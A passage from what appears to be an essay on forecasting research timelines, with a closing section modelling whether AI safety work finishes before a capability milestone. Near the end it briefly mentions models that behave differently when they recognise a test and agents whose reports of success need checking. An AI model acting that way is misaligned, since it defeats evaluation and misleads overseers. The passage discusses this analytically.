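| UK, before | 50 | 38% | – | – |
| UK, after | 39 | 5% | 50% | 62% |
| US, without the method | 68 | 8% | 70% | 53% |

The fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates the improvement. The Treasury reviewed large public projects in general, while the 39 later projects were all in transport. Park also had to leave out cancelled projects and any cost increases during planning. A bigger budget makes an overrun less likely even if nobody estimates any better, and people may spend the extra money because they have it. The comparison with the US is more convincing, since American planners aimed for a safer budget and still exceeded it more often.

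The uplifts seem to have corrected the bias but not the scatter. The British overruns had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, compared with 27 in the US, and one British project went 176% over budget.

Park measured only costs, but *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) also tested forecasts of time, using data from real projects. Reference class forecasting was more accurate than simulating the project's parts or extrapolating from its progress so far. Past data don't always help, though. In *A project effort estimation study*, software teams planned new projects using records of earlier ones, and the average error was 14–19% whichever approach they used.

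Researchers rarely have a reference class as good as the British one, in which 35 of the 39 projects were roads. In *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Moløkken retell a case from Kahneman and Tversky that is closer to research. The members of a team writing a textbook for a new school subject expected to need between 18 months and three years. When the leader asked an expert on the team how long similar groups had taken, the expert replied that most had never finished and the others had taken five to nine years, with a median of seven.

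Even the seven-year forecast was too optimistic for the team, because it was based only on groups that finished. If more than half of all groups never finish, a new group will probably miss any completion date it forecasts. A research organisation that deletes abandoned projects from its records would be unable to calculate this failure rate from them.

It can also be hard to tell which past cases are comparable. Experiments with small programs misled the experts who predicted the result of METR's trial, and past rewrites would have misled anyone estimating the Bun project. Relying on only the most similar case is risky too, because it may have been unusual. One government organisation based its plan for a software project on a similar one that had gone exceptionally well, and the new project ran far over. One rule of thumb is to average the closest case with the typical one. If the most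 similar training failure took two days to fix and the typical one took 12, a planner would allow seven days.

### Ranges built from past errors

A team can calculate a prediction interval from its past errors instead of asking people to guess one. In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg proposed that the team first select past projects whose estimates were about as uncertain as the new one. The team then lists how far off each estimate was, discards the highest and lowest 5%, and applies the remaining range to the new estimate. If 90% of similar projects took between 0.67 and 2.5 times their estimates, a new estimate of 100 hours gives a range of 67 to 250 hours.

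The first test of this method used 145 maintenance tasks, grouped by size and by how the company had estimated them. The 90% ranges contained 85% of the actual times, and the 60% ranges contained 58%. This test was slightly too easy, because the ranges for each task could be based on tasks the company finished later.

In a second test, 13 software professionals estimated a series of tasks and learned the actual time after each one. The table compares their own 90% ranges on the last five tasks with ranges that the researchers calculated from each person's earlier errors.

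| Source of the 90% range | Ranges containing the actual time | Typical width, relative to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The professional's judgement | 68% | 1.3 |
| The professional's past errors | 82% | 2.8 |

The calculated ranges contained the result more often mainly because they were wider. When Jørgensen and Sjøberg lowered the confidence level of the calculated ranges to match the professionals' hit rate of 68%, the calculated ranges were still wider (1.7 compared with 1.3). The professionals therefore had some idea of which tasks were uncertain, but underestimated the overall uncertainty.

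A team needs more past cases than most research groups have. Suppose it has n past overrun ratios and uses the lowest and highest as its range. If the new project comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any place in the order of all n + 1 ratios, so the chance that it falls inside the range is

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

With five past cases, that chance is 67%, and reaching 90% requires 19 cases. Each case also needs a clear end point. If a team keeps changing what counts as solving a blocker, its overrun ratios mean very little.

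Reminding people of past errors doesn't work nearly as well as calculating the range. Jørgensen and Moløkken had 19 teams at a Norwegian company estimate the same project and give a minimum and maximum they were almost sure of. Nine of the teams first had to recall how far similar projects had overrun. This raised their average minimum from 71% to 88% of the estimate, but their average maximum was about the same as the other teams' (146% compared with 150%). One team recalled that 80% of similar projects had overrun by at least 25%, then set its maximum at 120% of its estimate.

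The teams may have thought they were better than average, or wanted to look competent. To avoid the second problem, Jørgensen describes a method in which the organisation fixes the range (for example, half to twice the estimate) and asks only how likely the result is to fall inside it. In a test on maintenance tasks, people's stated confidence was closer to the actual hit rate when they used this method.

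### Splitting a task into parts

People usually predict that a task will take longer when they think about its parts. Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* reports a 2004 finding by Kruger and Evans that people who listed a task's steps gave longer estimates, which reduced the planning fallacy. In one such experiment, people expected to need eight and a half minutes to format a document, while those reminded of details such as italics and special characters expected to need about 13.

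Unpacking a task into its parts doesn't reliably make estimates more accurate. Huang (2021) had online workers unpack a to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy. Where unpacking does lengthen estimates, it helps only if the original ones were too short. In an experiment with office tasks, people who estimated each task separately gave totals that were 9–10% too high, while those who estimated the tasks together were 2–5% too high. In a similar experiment where people tended to underestimate, separate estimates were 0–8% too low and joint estimates were 13–26% too low.

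Splitting a project into activities can still give more accurate estimates than comparing it with a poorly chosen reference class of past projects. In Jørgensen, *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, seven teams each estimated one finished project by adding up estimates for its activities and another as a whole. Adding up activities gave average errors of 23% and 31% on the two projects, while estimating them as a whole gave 45% and 55%. Teams that estimated a project as a whole were accurate only if they could recall a very similar one. The size of the difference is uncertain because only seven teams took part.

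A team can't split an unsolved problem into parts it doesn't know about, such as a fifth possible cause of the diverged training run. A checklist based on earlier blockers would help with steps people tend to forget, such as waiting for computers or repeating a run. In one comparison, estimates were 10% too low on average for projects that used checklists and 38% too low for the others.

Thinking about what could go wrong helps less than one might expect. Jørgensen asked 13 software professionals to list reasons their estimates might be wrong, then let them revise. The estimates rose by only 10% on average, and four people lowered theirs. In another study, asking for a best-case estimate before a realistic one raised estimates by 30%.

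### Independent estimates and feedback

Averaging several people's estimates reduces scatter because their errors partly cancel. Suppose each person's errors have a σ of 0.69, as in Jones's collections of programming tasks. Averaging the logarithms of four independent estimates would halve this to about 0.35. But people who share a background make similar mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four estimates would reduce the σ only to 0.55, and adding more people could never reduce it below 0.49. This is one reason three to five people with different backgrounds are usually enough, as Jørgensen concluded from studies of judgement.

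Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. All 20 professionals who estimated the 2,400-hour project were too low, so their average was too.

Discussion can bring in information that averaging leaves out. In planning poker, a method used in software teams, people reveal their estimates at the same time, explain the highest and lowest, and then estimate again. In one study, planning poker reduced the median error from 50% to 33%. However, groups of students became more optimistic after discussing their plans, perhaps because they talked mainly about how they would succeed.

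Feedback improves people's sense of their own uncertainty more than it improves their estimates. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe an experiment in which 12 professionals gave 90% confidence ranges for 30 maintenance tasks and learned the actual time after each. The actual time fell within their ranges for 64% of the first ten tasks, 70% of the next ten and 81% of the last ten. But Jørgensen found little evidence that telling people how far they missed makes their next estimates more accurate. They probably also need to know why the work took longer than they estimated.

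Researchers get feedback on their time estimates slowly. Someone who clears one two-month blocker at a time would need five years to finish 30 of them, and by then the problems and tools would have changed. Short predictions, such as whether the next training run will succeed, would provide feedback sooner, though people who become good at them may still predict whole projects poorly.

### Revising an estimate midway

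When durations are skewed, a team is often wrong to assume that a blocker estimated at 10 days and still open on day 10 is nearly finished. The table assumes a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 days and a σ of 1.

| Days already spent | Median time remaining | Expected (mean) time remaining | Chance of finishing in the next 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 days | 16 days | 50% |
| 10 | 10 days | 18 days | 51% |
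| 20 | 12 days | 22 days | 44% |
| 30 | 14 days | 26 days | 39% |

To calculate the median time remaining, researchers can look only at blockers that last longer than the time already spent and find how much longer it takes until half of them are cleared. Half of all blockers last more than 10 days and a quarter last more than about 20, so a blocker still open on day 10 has an even chance of lasting almost another 10 days.

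The remaining time grows because a long delay is evidence that the blocker is hard. Suppose four in five blockers are routine, and half of the routine ones still open are cleared each week. The rest are hard and take a median of 20 weeks to clear. After three weeks, one in eight routine blockers is still open, compared with about nine in ten hard ones, so the chance that an open blocker is hard has risen from 20% to 64%.

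This depends on the scatter being wide. With a σ of 0.5, the expected time remaining falls from 11 days at the start to about 6 on day 10, and is still about 6 on day 20. On either day, the team should still add about six days to its plan.

Direct evidence about the problem should override these averages. If the team finds a faulty chip on day 20, it should estimate how long a replacement will take instead of adding 22 days. Likewise, once Rahtz had found his normalisation bug, the time he had spent looking for it was of little use in predicting how much work remained.

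### A safety project and an AI milestone

Many alignment plans depend on when the safety work will be finished and when AI will become capable enough to need it, and both dates are uncertain. Suppose a safety project is estimated to take 12 months and the AI milestone is estimated to be 18 months away. Assume these estimates are the medians of independent lognormal distributions, with σ = 0.6 for the project and σ = 0.4 for the milestone. All of these numbers are invented.

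The project finishes first if the logarithm of its time is smaller than the logarithm of the milestone's time. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so

chance that the project finishes first = Φ( ln(M / S) / √(σ_S² + σ_M²) )

Here S and M are the medians for the safety project and the milestone, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from the middle. With the original estimates:

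- ln(18 / 12) = 0.405
- √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.721
- 0.405 / 0.721 = 0.56, and Φ(0.56) = 71%

Now suppose that such projects typically take 1.3 times their estimate, roughly the average overrun of software projects, and that such milestones arrive in 0.8 times theirs, since AI has recently passed many milestones early. The medians become 15.6 and 14.4 months:

- ln(14.4 / 15.6) = −0.080
- −0.080 / 0.721 = −0.11, and Φ(−0.11) = 46%

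Two fairly modest corrections change the plan's forecast from probable success to probable failure. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that the project finishes first |
|---|---|
| Only the project's overrun (1.3) | 58% |
| Only the early milestone (0.8) | 60% |
| Both corrections | 46% |
| Both, but the project takes twice its estimate | 24% |
| Project and milestone both take 1.3 times their estimates | 71% |
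| Both corrections, with a σ of 1 for the project | 47% |
| Both corrections, with a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two times | 44% |
| Both corrections, and a one in five chance that the group abandons the project | 36% |

The scatter hardly matters once the two medians are close. The result depends much more on the ratio of the two corrections. The milestone's estimate is 1.5 times the project's, so the project loses its lead if its overrun ratio is more than 1.5 times the milestone's. Here the overrun ratios are 1.3 for the project and 0.8 for the milestone. The project's is about 1.6 times the milestone's, so the project loses its lead.

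Neither correction is well established for safety research. The software figure of 1.3 is an average, and the typical project may overrun by less. Forecasts of AI milestones have been wrong in both directions, and company leaders' forecasts for their own laboratories have tended to be too early. If the milestone estimate came from such a leader, 0.8 would be the wrong correction.

### Starting early, working in stages and stopping

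Starting earlier is the most direct way to improve these odds. If both corrections apply, starting the project six months sooner raises the group's chance of finishing first from 46% to about 67%. But the group then has to study today's models, and its results may not apply to the models that reach the milestone. Early work is therefore safest on things that later models will probably also need, such as better tests and tools.

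A group can also arrange the work so that part of it is useful before the whole is finished. Suppose the first stage is estimated to take four months and would produce a working detector for one kind of dangerous behaviour. Allowing for the same overrun and scatter, the detector has a 92% chance of being ready before the milestone. This helps only if the detector works without the later stages.

Stopping rules are easier to follow if a team chooses them before it starts. Suppose a different approach has a 42% chance of clearing the blocker within 10 days. In the earlier example, the current approach has a slightly better chance on day 20 (44%) but a worse one on day 30 (39%). The time already spent matters only because it changes the chance of success. A stopping rule also leaves a record of when and why the team gave up, which later planners can use as a censored case.

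### Tying deployment to results

A company could deploy a model as soon as it reaches the milestone, or wait until the safety project has succeeded. With both corrections, a company that deploys at the milestone would do so without the finished safety work 54% of the time. Waiting avoids this, but when the project is late, the company would have to wait an average of 12 months after the milestone.

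A delay that long would put the company under pressure to weaken its test or declare success early. The test therefore has to be specific and written down before the results come in, as it was for Anthropic's jailbreak goal. Someone outside the project should also grade the results. Park reports that Kahneman expected reference class forecasting to work even when planners had political reasons to understate costs, as long as an independent agency checked their forecasts.

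A result-based rule also makes an accurate estimate less important. If a company waits until the safety work is finished, it loses time when the estimate is wrong, but the deployment is no less safe. However, the rule binds only the companies that adopt it, so a competitor could deploy a similar model in the meantime.

### Whether AI will speed up safety research too

An important objection to the calculation is that the AI systems that bring the milestone closer will also speed up safety research. OpenAI's Superalignment plan relied on this idea. If AI makes both kinds of work twice as fast from the start, both medians halve, so their ratio and the chance that the safety project finishes first stay the same. However, people would have half as much time to review results and make decisions.

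People usually reply that AI speeds up work most when a computer can check the answer, and that much safety research is hard to check. Suppose AI does checkable work four times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest. If 80% of the work towards the milestone is checkable, that work will take 0.8 / 4 + 0.2, or 40%, of its original time. If 60% of the safety work is checkable, the safety work will take 55% of its original time.

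Leaving out the 0.8 correction for early milestones and keeping only the project's overrun avoids counting AI's contribution twice. The safety project would then have a 58% chance of finishing first without help from AI, and 40% with it. If the shares of checkable work were swapped, the chance would rise to 74%. The shares are invented, but the outcome depends on which kind of research has more checkable work.

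AI has already done well at removing known kinds of bad behaviour and searching for jailbreaks, two kinds of safety work with clearly checkable results. It has done much worse at open-ended work such as designing new evaluations, and someone still has to check agents' reports of success.

Some parts of capability research, such as choosing which experiments to run, are also hard to check, but a bad choice usually shows up later as a weaker model. A safety method can pass every available test and still fail in a situation nobody tested, especially if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. AI will therefore probably speed up safety research less overall than capability research, though nobody has measured the two speed-ups side by side.

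Companies could make up some of the difference by giving safety teams more AI agents and computing power. That would help most with running experiments and searching for known failures, and less where people have to judge the results, because a team with ten times as many agents would also have ten times as many results to review.
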